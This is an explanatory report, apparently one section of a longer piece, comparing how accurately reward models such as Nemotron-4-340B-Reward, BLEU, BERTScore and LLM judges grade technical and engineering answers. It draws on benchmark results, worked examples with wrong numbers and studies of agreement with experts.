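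One code task shows how small the errors can be. It requires a function that rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. The longer version of this answer includes the false claim that the function "rounds away from zero for halfway cases". The program runs, reads well and gives the right result for almost every input.

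A mathematics problem asks where the function tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and the wrong answer correctly states that arccos(0) is π/2 but then excludes x = 1 instead of x = 0. The answer contains everything a grader needs to find the mistake, but the grader has to follow the argument.

Liu and colleagues also give a factual example about Schrödinger's cat, with scores from a different reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

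| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" for "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong: as above, plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The wrong word lowers the answer's score by 0.01 points, and an extra clause with no relevant information raises it by 0.19. The comparison between the first two answers still counts as a win in pairwise accuracy. An inverted trench slope is the same kind of error, since the answer has the same words and digits in a different order.

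### Nine comparisons for each question

Liu and colleagues produced every answer in three styles to measure style bias, the tendency to score length, formatting or tone instead of content. GPT-4o normally writes detailed answers with Markdown headings, bold type and lists. They had it remove the formatting to get a plain detailed version, then summarise that version to get a short one. In chat, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the short style, 351 in the plain detailed style and 423 with Markdown. The lengths vary proportionally less in mathematics, from 319 to 720 tokens, because even a short solution must include its steps.

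Each of the three right versions then meets each of the three wrong ones, which makes nine comparisons per question:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers cases where the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard accuracy covers cases where the wrong answer is. The overall average weights all three equally.

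A grader that always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100% on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and about 50% on normal ones. A grader that ignored style would do equally well on all three. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures style bias, and normal accuracy measures how well the grader finds the error when style gives no clue.

### Nemotron's results

Here is how Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did in 2024. The safety row averages the two kinds of safety question.

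| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics | 76.2% | 60.2% | 43.0% | 59.8% |
| Code | 69.0% | 60.5% | 48.5% | 59.4% |
| Safety | 92.5% | 89.3% | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| **All** | **81.0%** | **71.4%** | **56.1%** | **69.5%** |

In mathematics, style affected the results more than correctness did. When both answers had the same style, the right one won 60.2% of the time, about ten points better than guessing. Giving one answer the more elaborate style raised its win rate by 16 or 17 points. When the wrong answer had that advantage, the right one won only 43.0% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Random variation is unlikely to explain this result, since the right answer won 682 of 1,587 comparisons on 529 problems. Even if each problem counted as a single observation, the standard error would be about two points.

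The 48.5% on hard code comparisons is a different matter. With only 228 problems, it is indistinguishable from guessing.

The overall figures overstate how well the model grades technical answers because they include safety. Most safety pairs depend on whether an answer refuses a request, which is easy to see and unrelated to technical correctness. Without the safety pairs, the overall average falls from 69.5% to 63.5% and hard accuracy from 56.1% to 47.9%.

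Chat may be the closest match to the trench question, since both depend on a fact missing from the question. When the two answers had the same style, the model scored the wrong one higher in about a quarter of the comparisons. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, this happened close to half the time. A terse correct reply from a site engineer would be at a disadvantage against a long, well-formatted one with the wrong slope.

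Nemotron did comparatively well by the standards of 2024. It came third of nearly 40 models, and its style bias was milder than that of the leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 70.1% overall but only 28.4% on hard mathematics and 30.7% on hard code. Nemotron had the highest average on code, although NVIDIA had removed code from its training prompts, so the skill presumably came from its base model. But size did not guarantee good results. The 7-billion-parameter internlm2-7b-reward averaged 71.4% in mathematics and still scored 67.0% on the hard comparisons.

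### Does the separate correctness score help?

A reward model with separate outputs for correctness and verbosity should be able to give a long wrong answer a high verbosity score and a low correctness score. Liu and colleagues tested this on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward by plotting the two scores for short and detailed answers, both right and wrong. If the outputs worked as intended, the four groups would each fall in a different corner of the plot.

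On safety questions, the correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors in these subjects.

The plots pool answers from many questions, so right and wrong answers can overlap even if the correctness score is higher for the right answer in every pair. For example, if the right and wrong answers score 3.2 and 3.0 on one problem, and 2.6 and 2.4 on another, the right answer scores higher in each pair, but the wrong answer to the first problem still outscores the right answer to the second. The overlap does mean that no single pass mark can separate all the right answers from all the wrong ones.

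Nemotron's pairwise accuracies are harder to interpret because it returns five scores, and two answers can each be ahead on some of them. Liu and colleagues say they used "element-wise comparison of the reward vectors" for such models, meaning score by score, but they don't explain how they turned five comparisons into one result.

Nemotron's published accuracies are consistent with one verdict per pair. Each corresponds to a whole number of wins out of the number of comparisons, such as 682 out of 1,587. Averaging five separate verdicts would rarely produce whole numbers every time. Requiring the right answer to lead on all five scores would have produced much lower accuracies, since a right answer has no reason to be more verbose than a wrong one.

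This leaves either a combined total or a single score as the likely basis. The choice could raise or lower the figures, because a total with NVIDIA's weights subtracts points for verbosity, which would help a short correct answer, but adds points for complexity, which might help a long wrong one. The 59.8% and 59.4% are therefore best read as results for the model as a whole, and only the plots give direct evidence here about the correctness score.

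### Newer reward models on RM-Bench

Scores rose quickly in 2025. The HelpSteer3 paper by Wang and colleagues reports results for several new NVIDIA models, which the table compares with the two older ones:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Hard, all domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.8% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 64.3% | 57.4% | 48.0% | 70.7% |
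| HelpSteer3 model, English data | 84.5% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 79.9% |
| HelpSteer3 model, multilingual data | 82.4% | 66.8% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Generative model, multilingual data, average of 32 scores | 93.2% | 79.0% | 75.9% | 85.5% |

The best grader available in 2026 could do at least this well. These results also show that RewardBench was a poor guide to progress. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward beat its predecessor by 4.4 points on Reasoning in RewardBench, but it did slightly worse on RM-Bench's code and eight points worse on hard comparisons.

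The largest gain in mathematics came from the generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before judging an answer. One version reached 91.2% when trained on preference data from HelpSteer2, the dataset behind Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. A model trained on the same preferences that output only a score got 74.1%. The two started from different language models, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that the human data was not the main obstacle and that a grader finds more mistakes when it can work through the problem first.

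The multilingual model showed less style bias than the English-data model, but still showed some. When both answers were short, the English-data model chose the right one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was detailed and the right one was short, and to 54.9% when the wrong answer also used Markdown. The multilingual model started at 84.7% and fell only to 78.3% and 76.7% in the same two cases. A good average score can therefore hide a large weakness on one type of answer pair.

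Human ratings from specialists don't necessarily remove the bias either. Wang and colleagues trained one model only on code preferences from annotators with software engineering experience. Its accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs was just 65.5%, and across all domains it scored 94.0% on easy comparisons but 52.2% on hard ones. The annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. The model apparently learned those preferences too, so its scores partly reflect qualities such as readable comments, which matter in real software but don't make a program correct.

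### One right answer among four

Malik and colleagues made guessing less effective in RewardBench 2. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the grader has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random scoring succeeds only 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests, so they are less likely to be in a reward model's training data.

The mathematics questions are closer to engineering than those in RM-Bench. They range from school physics and geometry to university chemistry and calculus, and the wrong answers contain mistakes that language models made without being told to. The researchers used majority voting to find likely right and wrong answers, then checked every sample by hand. Among the leading graders, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score, 84.1%, and chose the right answer to 77.6% of the mathematics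 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 89.8% in mathematics but 79.5% overall. The published list of leading models does not include Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

The factuality questions are a weaker test of truth than their name suggests. Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer as accurate or inaccurate, kept the answers they agreed on, and spot-checked the results by hand. Skywork's 84.6% in this category therefore mainly measures agreement with two other models. If both labelling models made the same error about a technical standard, a grader that also made it would gain points.

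The benchmark's Ties section uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good grader should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be bigger than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring right answers. Engineering has many such cases. For example, "1.5H:1V" and "34 degrees from horizontal" describe the same trench slope, and a grader that scores one much higher than the other adds noise to comparisons. Skywork scored 81.2% on Ties, while the best of the leading models scored 90.6%.

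### Probing a reward model for correctness

Pairwise tests show which answer a reward model scores higher, but not why. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. A reward model gave 1.23 to a short correct answer and −0.92 to a long one that described protein synthesis instead. The lower score may reflect the error or just the length.

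Huo and colleagues froze a reward model and trained a small classifier to predict human ratings from only the vector h, which the model computes just before its final score. If the classifier succeeds, h contains information about the rated quality. They repeated this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The correctness test used 1,038 answers.

Correctness was the hardest quality to recover when the classifier had to distinguish incorrect, partially correct and correct answers. The best result for correctness in the main comparison was 51.5%, while the best results for the other five qualities ranged from 61.3% for complexity to 87.3% for harmlessness.

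With only two labels, correct and incorrect, the highest accuracy for correctness was 74.5%. That figure may be misleading, because two reward models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, both scored exactly 74.5%, as they would if they gave every answer the more common label. With three labels, the same two models scored only 28.2% and 27.2%.

The study is consistent with the overlap in Nemotron's correctness scores but doesn't explain it. It covers only reward models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and a much larger one might encode more information. The labels are human ratings from the original HelpSteer dataset, where a single annotator marked each answer, so some of the classifier's failures could come from inconsistent ratings. Even a classifier that predicted those ratings perfectly would not show that the reward model can recognise a factual error the annotators missed.

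### Are these tests unfairly hard?

A team that already uses reward scores could object that the pairs are adversarial, because researchers picked or planted errors to fool graders and then gave the wrong answers a better style. Everyday wrong answers often contain several errors, and a careful, detailed answer is often the better one. On this view, RM-Bench measures the worst case and RewardBench is closer to normal work.

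The objection has some merit. The chat errors in RM-Bench are planted, and the hard comparisons deliberately put the right answer at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues also dropped the mathematics and code problems that GPT-4o always solved or always failed, keeping only those on which it was inconsistent. A random sample of questions would include more that are easy to grade.

But the errors in RM-Bench's mathematics and code answers are GPT-4o's own, from ordinary attempts to solve the problem, and are the kind a team would want an automatic grader to catch. The restyling doesn't explain Nemotron's low scores either, because it reached only 60.2% in mathematics and 60.5% in code when both answers had the same style. A generative reward model got 93.5% of the mathematics comparisons right in 2025, so mislabelled or impossible pairs cannot account for much of Nemotron's error in mathematics.

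How much this matters depends on the share of pairs that differ only subtly. Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of answers, 80 with an obvious difference and 20 with a subtle one. If it gets 95% of the obvious pairs and 60% of the subtle pairs right, its overall accuracy is 88%. But eight of its 12 mistakes are on the subtle pairs, where a human reader is also most likely to miss the error. As language models make fewer obvious mistakes, the share of subtle pairs grows and the same grader's accuracy falls.

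## How do reward scores compare with BLEU and BERTScore?

BLEU and BERTScore compare an answer with a reference answer, while a reward model scores it without one. In a 2025 comparison on everyday chatbot questions, BLEU picked the answer that users preferred almost as often as a large reward model did (74% of pairs versus 78%). On technical questions, all three can give a high score to an answer with one wrong number.

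### How BLEU works

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the BLEU metric for machine translation. The metric is based on the idea that a good translation shares many word sequences with human translations (*BLEU Deconstructed*, 2013).

BLEU counts sequences of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each length n, it calculates a precision, the share of the answer's sequences that also occur in the reference:

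$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min(\text{count of } g \text{ in answer},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in answer}}$$

The sum runs over the distinct n-word sequences g in the answer. The minimum "clips" each sequence's count to its count in the reference, so if the reference contains "bolts" once, an answer that repeats "bolts" five times gets credit for one.

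Precision alone would favour very short answers, so BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases}1 & c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r\end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the answer and r is the length of the reference. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because the precisions are multiplied, a single zero makes the score zero. This happens often when BLEU grades one short answer at a time, but rarely in translation research, where the counts usually cover a whole test set. To avoid zeros, many programs add a small amount to the counts, which is called smoothing.

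### A wrong number and a different wording

Suppose the reference answer is "Tighten the M12 bolts to 85 N·m in a star pattern". Answer A is identical except that it gives the torque as 58 N·m, which is wrong. Answer B reads "Torque to 85 N·m, working across opposite bolts", which is right. With "N·m" as one word and no punctuation, the counts are:

| | Answer A (wrong) | Answer B (right) |
|---|---|---|
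| One-word sequences | 10/11 | 4/8 |
| Two-word sequences | 8/10 | 2/7 |
| Three-word sequences | 6/9 | 1/6 |
| Four-word sequences | 4/8 | 0/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.69 |
| **BLEU** | **0.70** | **0** |

Answer B still scores far below answer A after smoothing. Adding one to the numerator and denominator of every n-gram precision except the first gives A a BLEU score of about 0.73 and B about 0.21.

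BLEU also doesn't measure how serious a mismatch is. Answer A would still score 0.70 if it gave the torque as 8,500 N·m, or as "85.0 N·m", which is correct. In a longer answer, one wrong number lowers the score even less. A 100-word answer that copies the reference except for one number in the middle scores about 0.97.

If a second reference used the same words as answer B, B would score 1. Answer A would still score 0.70, because extra references can add matches but can't remove any. More references can therefore raise the BLEU scores of right answers in unusual wording, but they don't lower the scores of answers with wrong numbers.

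### How BERTScore works

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) aims to give credit for paraphrases. It points out that for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore runs both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It then compares every token in one text with every token in the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Greedy matching pairs each token with its most similar counterpart, even if that counterpart is already paired with another token.

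For a reference x with tokens x<sub>i</sub> and an answer y with tokens y<sub>j</sub>, recall averages the best similarities of the reference's tokens, and precision averages those of the answer's tokens:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(x_i, y_j)$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall is low if the answer leaves out something in the reference, and precision is low if it adds something the reference lacks. F1 combines the two, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general use.

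BERTScore should penalise answer B less than BLEU does, because "Torque" and "Tighten" are likely to have similar vectors in this context. It will still probably score answer A higher. Suppose each of A's ten unchanged words has a similarity of 0.98 with its counterpart, and "58" has a similarity of 0.80 with "85". Precision and recall are then both 0.96. Even if the two numbers had a similarity of only 0.50, the score would be 0.94. To score as high, answer B would need the same average similarity, even though the words in "working across opposite" would have to be matched with those in "in a star pattern".

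BERTScore has an optional setting that gives more weight to rare tokens. It could make the torque value count for more, but "M12" and "star" are rare too, and the setting doesn't make "58" any less similar to "85".

### Numbers, opposites and word order

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences that differed only in a number. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% had a similarity of 0.97. A larger numerical difference could even produce a higher score. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.964 against a version with 3.56% and 0.976 against a version with 40%.

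The paper attributes BERTScore's errors on numbers to its tokenizer and its greedy matching. The tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so no single vector represents the whole value. Greedy matching then pairs "4" with "40" because their vectors are similar, so two values that differ tenfold get a high similarity score.

A larger test used thousands of sentences from company filings, news and social media with altered numbers. BERTScore rated the version with the closest number above the one with the furthest number in 92% of cases when the changes were random, and in 83% when they followed rules such as shifting a date or adding a decimal. So BERTScore usually gives the closer number a higher score, but the difference is often too small to separate a right answer from a wrong one.

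They also compared number changes across different sentences, where accuracy was 48%, about the same as guessing. That result is probably not as bad as it looks, because they measured each change in absolute terms. A change from 1,000 to 1,100 counted as larger than a change from 2 to 20, but a metric could reasonably score the second change as larger.

Training on specialist text made little difference. FinBERT, a version of BERT further trained on 1.8 million financial documents, was within two percentage points of ordinary BERT on the accuracy tests. A version trained on engineering manuals might have the same weakness, since the tokenizer and the matching would be unchanged.

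Other studies found similar problems in translation. In an example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the BERTScore by 0.28%. The example came from a search for changes that would fool the metric, so it doesn't show how often such errors raise the score. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one critical error in sentiment. It attributes this to words with opposite meanings having similar vectors. An engineering answer that says to "open" a valve instead of "close" it could get a high score for the same reason.

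Word order matters for answers like the upside-down trench slope, which swaps the two halves of a ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested how BLEU and BERTScore handle word order, using pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". True paraphrases scored higher than false ones 53% of the time with BLEU and 69% with BERTScore, compared with 50% for guessing.

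### What a reward model can catch

As with the trench slope, a reward model can catch the error in answer A only if it learned the right figure during training. General knowledge may not be enough, because 58 and 85 N·m are both plausible torques for an M12 bolt, and the right one depends on the bolt's strength, its lubrication and the joint.

A reward model has some advantages over the similarity metrics. If its training covered bolts, it could give a low score to an absurd torque of 8,500 N·m and credit answer B as a sensible instruction without comparing B's wording to a reference answer. It might still score B lower for being short.

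The reference answer contains the one fact needed to reject answer A, but BLEU and BERTScore average that fact with ten matching words. Huang and colleagues suggest combining vector similarity with an explicit comparison of the numbers, which would catch the error. An LLM judge can also compare an answer with the reference point by point. In *Evaluating Quality of Answers for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Garcia Hernandez and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 with a reference answer agreed with experts on 83% of accept-or-reject decisions.

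### Agreement with human ratings

Similarity metrics are better at comparing whole systems than at grading single texts. Zhang and colleagues averaged each system's scores over a test set of German-to-English translations and found that the averages correlated with human judgements at 0.97 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore. Errors on individual sentences largely cancel out in such averages.

For single sentences, Kendall's correlation measures agreement with people by counting how many pairs of translations a metric puts in the same order as they do. Across seven languages translated into English, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.42 for BLEU and from 0.26 to 0.55 for BERTScore, so BLEU ordered roughly 57% to 71% of pairs correctly and BERTScore 63% to 78%. A team may be able to use such a metric to find out which of two chatbots is better, but can't use it to decide whether a particular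 answer is safe to send.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, compared BLEU directly with reward models. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbot answers and choose the better one. The prompts had no reference answers, so they had strong language models write some. They then measured how often each grader chose the same answer as the user:

| Grader | Agreement with users |
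|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from a strong model such as GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest model instead of 77.6%. With either figure, the gap to BLEU is small, considering that BLEU only counts words. BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

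The table also shows how much BLEU depends on its reference. With a poor reference, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer answer. The reference's length also mattered. Agreement fell to 69.5% with references from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a strong model but wrote references 4.5 times as long as the answers.

These results don't transfer easily to engineering. The users chose the answer they preferred, which may not have been the correct one. Chang and colleagues also excluded ties and any pair with an answer under ten words, which would rule out an answer as short as B. In a larger sample split by subject, BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways. Engineering answers have this problem with units and ratios as well as equations.

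### What a reference adds

Chang and colleagues put BLEU and reward model scores on a common scale and averaged them, using a single reference. The average agreed with users better than either score did alone, which suggests that BLEU adds information the reward model lacks.

Some of that information is factual. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The answer with the same language headings and 6.1 billion figure as the reference got a BLEU score of 0.18, while the other answer got 0.10. The matching figure contributed to the difference.

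A training experiment by Chang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter language model to score higher on BLEU, which rewards similarity to reference answers, and another to score higher on the 8-billion-parameter reward model. They then used an automatic tool to check the factual claims in both models' answers. The BLEU-trained model was more accurate on two of three question sets and about equal on the third. The tool did not check whether the claims answered the question.

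Reference-based metrics also take much less compute to run. BLEU was up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is much smaller than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. BERTScore can process about 190 sentence pairs per second on a single consumer graphics card from 2017. Most of the effort in using these metrics goes into obtaining a trustworthy reference.

### DesignQA

DesignQA is a set of 1,449 questions about the rules of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design and build a racing car. *MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used these questions to test a system that finds relevant pages of the 140-page rulebook and passes them to a language model.

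Two groups of questions ask whether a design complies with a rule. "Dimension" questions use engineering drawings, and "functional performance" questions use material such as stress simulations and data tables. Each answer has a yes or no, which a program can check, and an explanation, which the researchers compared with one a person wrote. For this comparison they used BLEU with sequences of up to two words, the word-overlap metric ROUGE, and cosine similarity. The cosine similarity is related to BERTScore, but it compares one vector for each whole explanation instead of matching individual tokens.

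Here are some of the results for functional performance:

| System | Accuracy | BLEU | ROUGE | Vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with retrieved text | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.0 with retrieved text | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o with the whole rulebook | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| MCERF, basic version with GPT-5-mini | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| MCERF, with images also described in text | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

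LLaVA got more than half of the decisions wrong but had a higher BLEU score than the best version of MCERF. On average, the five MCERF versions were more accurate than the seven older systems (0.80 against 0.71) but had lower BLEU scores (0.11 against 0.19). Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues explain that the newer models often gave sound reasons in a different structure and wording from the reference, while Gemini's explanations were closer to the reference in length and form. They advise against using metrics like BLEU as the main criteria.

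GPT-4o with the whole rulebook did well on both BLEU and accuracy, but across the 12 systems with both kinds of score, BLEU was a weak guide to which made better decisions. In the published figures, its correlation with accuracy is 0.25 for functional performance and 0.46 for dimensions. Vector similarity was a fairly good guide, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.76.

These numbers should be read with some caution. Nearly all the functional-performance accuracies are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were only about 16 questions. Accuracy also measures only the yes-or-no decision, so a system could get credit for a correct decision with a bad explanation. The results also don't show how well either metric would grade a single answer.

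Word overlap is a better measure when the task is to copy text. Another group of DesignQA questions asks for the exact text of a rule, and the benchmark grades answers by the words they share with the rule. Even there, a wrong number lowers the score only a little. One rule reads "The vehicle must have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm." An answer that changed only the number, to 1255, would share nine of the ten words and score 0.90.

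### BERTScore and expert ratings

In *Essence Coach*, Nicoletti and Ciancarini (2026) tested a chatbot for Essence, a standard for describing how software teams work. Four language models answered 30 questions, with and without access to documents about the standard. Three experts rated the answers from 1 to 3 for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, without knowing which model had written them.

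The documents raised the average rating of every model. The smallest gain was from 2.1 to 2.4 and the largest from 2.0 to 2.7. BERTScore also rose, its precision more than its recall. Nicoletti and Ciancarini take the higher precision to mean that the answers became more accurate. But precision measures only how well the words of an answer match those of the reference, so answer A would have a high precision despite its wrong torque.

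The design of the study also makes agreement between BERTScore and the experts more likely. The researchers wrote the reference answers and checked them against the documents that the chatbot could retrieve, so access to those documents could bring its answers closer to the references in both wording and content. The experts' ratings suggest that the content did improve, but closer wording could have raised BERTScore even without better content.

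The choice of reference can also determine which answers score well. *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) compared answers to 53 questions from patients about laboratory tests. With GPT-4's answers as the reference, GPT-3.5's answers were the most similar and those from human users of Yahoo! Answers the least. Medical experts who rated the answers to seven of the questions also preferred GPT-4's answers to the human ones. The human answers may therefore have scored low partly because they were worse, but GPT-3.5 comes from the same company as GPT-4 and probably writes in a similar style, and similarity scores can't separate the effects of quality and style.

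### When the scores disagree

The raw scores are not comparable. A good explanation can have a BLEU score of 0.12, and a correctness score of 3 out of 4 doesn't correspond to a BLEU score of 0.75. A disagreement between metrics means that they rank answers differently, or that an answer scores high relative to other answers on one metric and low on the other.

An answer with a low BLEU score and a high reward score may be correct but worded differently from the reference, like answer B, or it may be fluent but give the wrong torque. When BLEU is high and the reward score is low, the reward model may have penalised a serious error in a near-copy of the reference, or it may favour longer answers. Scoring the reference with the reward model helps distinguish these two causes. If the reference also gets a low score, the model probably penalises its style or fails to identify it as correct.

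In each case, the quickest check is to look at where the answer differs from the reference, starting with numbers, units, conditions and words such as "not" or "clockwise". This takes far less time than grading the whole answer.

### When they agree

Agreement among the three graders is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. BLEU and BERTScore use the same reference, so an error in it affects both scores. Both also give little weight to a single number, so they can miss a wrong one. A reward model uses no reference, so it avoids reference errors, but it can miss the same wrong number because it isn't given the correct value. Answer A could therefore get high scores from all three.

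Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers contain a wrong value, and that each of the three graders passes 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If the graders' mistakes were independent, about 6% of the answers that passed all three would still be wrong. If all three passed the same answers, nearly 9% would be wrong, only slightly less than the 10% before grading.

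## How well do reward scores agree with expert judgement?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's scores with engineers' marks for the same answers, or an engineering study that reports its scores beside BLEU or BERTScore. All the evidence is therefore indirect. In an experiment on railway regulations, a newer NVIDIA reward model scored synthetic questions above experts' questions once a language model had reworded them. In a survey of scientists, a leading reward model agreed with their judgements only about half the time, while models trained on scientists' ratings did clearly better. Other studies compare experts with LLM judges, which may make different mistakes from reward models.

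### How engineering studies grade answers

Recent engineering studies have mostly used an LLM judge with a reference answer. In telecommunications, *ARMOR* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to compare each open-ended answer with the reference and return a single number. If the grading fails, the answer gets a zero, so a low average can be partly due to software faults. *ChipLingo* (2026) takes a similar approach to thousands of short-answer questions about chip-design software, because string matching can't judge such answers accurately. For industrial maintenance, *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026) uses reference answers validated by subject-matter experts, and also checks whether each answer is based on verifiable evidence about the machine.

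In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) used several graders to evaluate language models on nuclear licensing work. The strongest models reached up to 100% accuracy against expert-verified answers, though slight changes to the prompt could produce wrong answers. An automatic grader scored weaker models on 450 questions about an application to raise a plant's power output, and none got above 60%. Software also wrote those questions and their reference answers, so the scores depend on whether it interpreted the application correctly.

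The researchers in these studies had reference answers, so they had little need for a grader that works without one, such as a reward model. The absence of reward models therefore isn't evidence that they grade engineering answers badly.

*Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (2024) used criteria closer to the attributes that Nemotron scores. A person compared the answers with the ground truth, and GPT-4 scored them from 0 to 100 on six criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The prompt included an instruction not to let the length or order of the answers influence the scores. Users can't give a reward model like Nemotron such an instruction, although an LLM judge may not follow it fully.

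A study of automotive engineering allows a rough comparison between people and an LLM judge. Choi, Byun and Chung (2025), in *Trustworthy Answers, Messier Data*, built a system that looks up company documents before it answers. They had an LLM judge rate its answers from 1 to 5 against those of a system without access to the documents. A later version of the paper, *Reference-Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering over Heterogeneous Proprietary Documents* (2025), adds human ratings. The documents raised the average ratings by these amounts:

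| Criterion | Human raters | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +1.79 | +1.94 |
| Informativeness | +1.33 | +1.16 |
| Helpfulness | +1.08 | +1.67 |

The average gain in correctness was similar whether the judge or people did the grading, but the gain in helpfulness was about 55% larger with the judge. These averages don't show how often the judge and the people agreed about a particular answer, since they could disagree about which answers are right and still produce the same average gain.

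### Two energy experts and 11 LLM judges

*Towards EnergyGPT* (Chebbi and Kolade, 2025) provides the most detailed engineering evidence, comparing graders answer by answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, answered 118 questions about energy. Two human experts and eleven LLM judges each marked every answer from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including correctness. The table below shows how closely some of the judges matched the average of the two experts. The first row shows how closely the experts agreed with each other. All figures are averages over the seven criteria.

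| Grader | Correlation | Average gap in points | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert against the other | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.82 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 2.86 | 0.37 |

No AI judge agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other, even though the judges had a slightly easier comparison. They were compared with the average of two experts' marks, which is steadier than one expert's marks and therefore easier to match. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the experts' marks, while GPT-4.1 Mini came closest to their ranking of the answers.

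Some errors were much larger than the average. GPT-4.1 Mini was at least three points away from the experts in about 11% of its marks, and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 5%. Chebbi and Kolade found that in these cases both judges tended to be too lenient with fluent answers that were partly wrong. Some questions asked for an exact value or a recent cost, and the answering model made up a plausible number. The experts often gave such answers low marks for correctness, while GPT-4.1 Mini often gave them 7 to 9. On average, it marked correctness about 1.7 points too high.

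Claude Sonnet 4 was less lenient. It marked more harshly than the experts did when an answer had the right idea but lacked technical detail. HelpSteer2's combined mark for accuracy and completeness can have the same effect.

The judges did better at ranking whole systems. Chebbi and Kolade trained two specialised versions of the Llama model on energy literature, and both judges ranked the three models in the same order as the experts for factual and technical quality. Separate marks for communication and technical quality still matter, because a grader that treats clearer answers as more accurate would have credited one of the specialised versions with real technical progress. According to the experts, that version's answers improved by 1.25 points in clarity and other aspects of communication, but by only 0.23 points in factual and technical quality, a gain that was not statistically significant.

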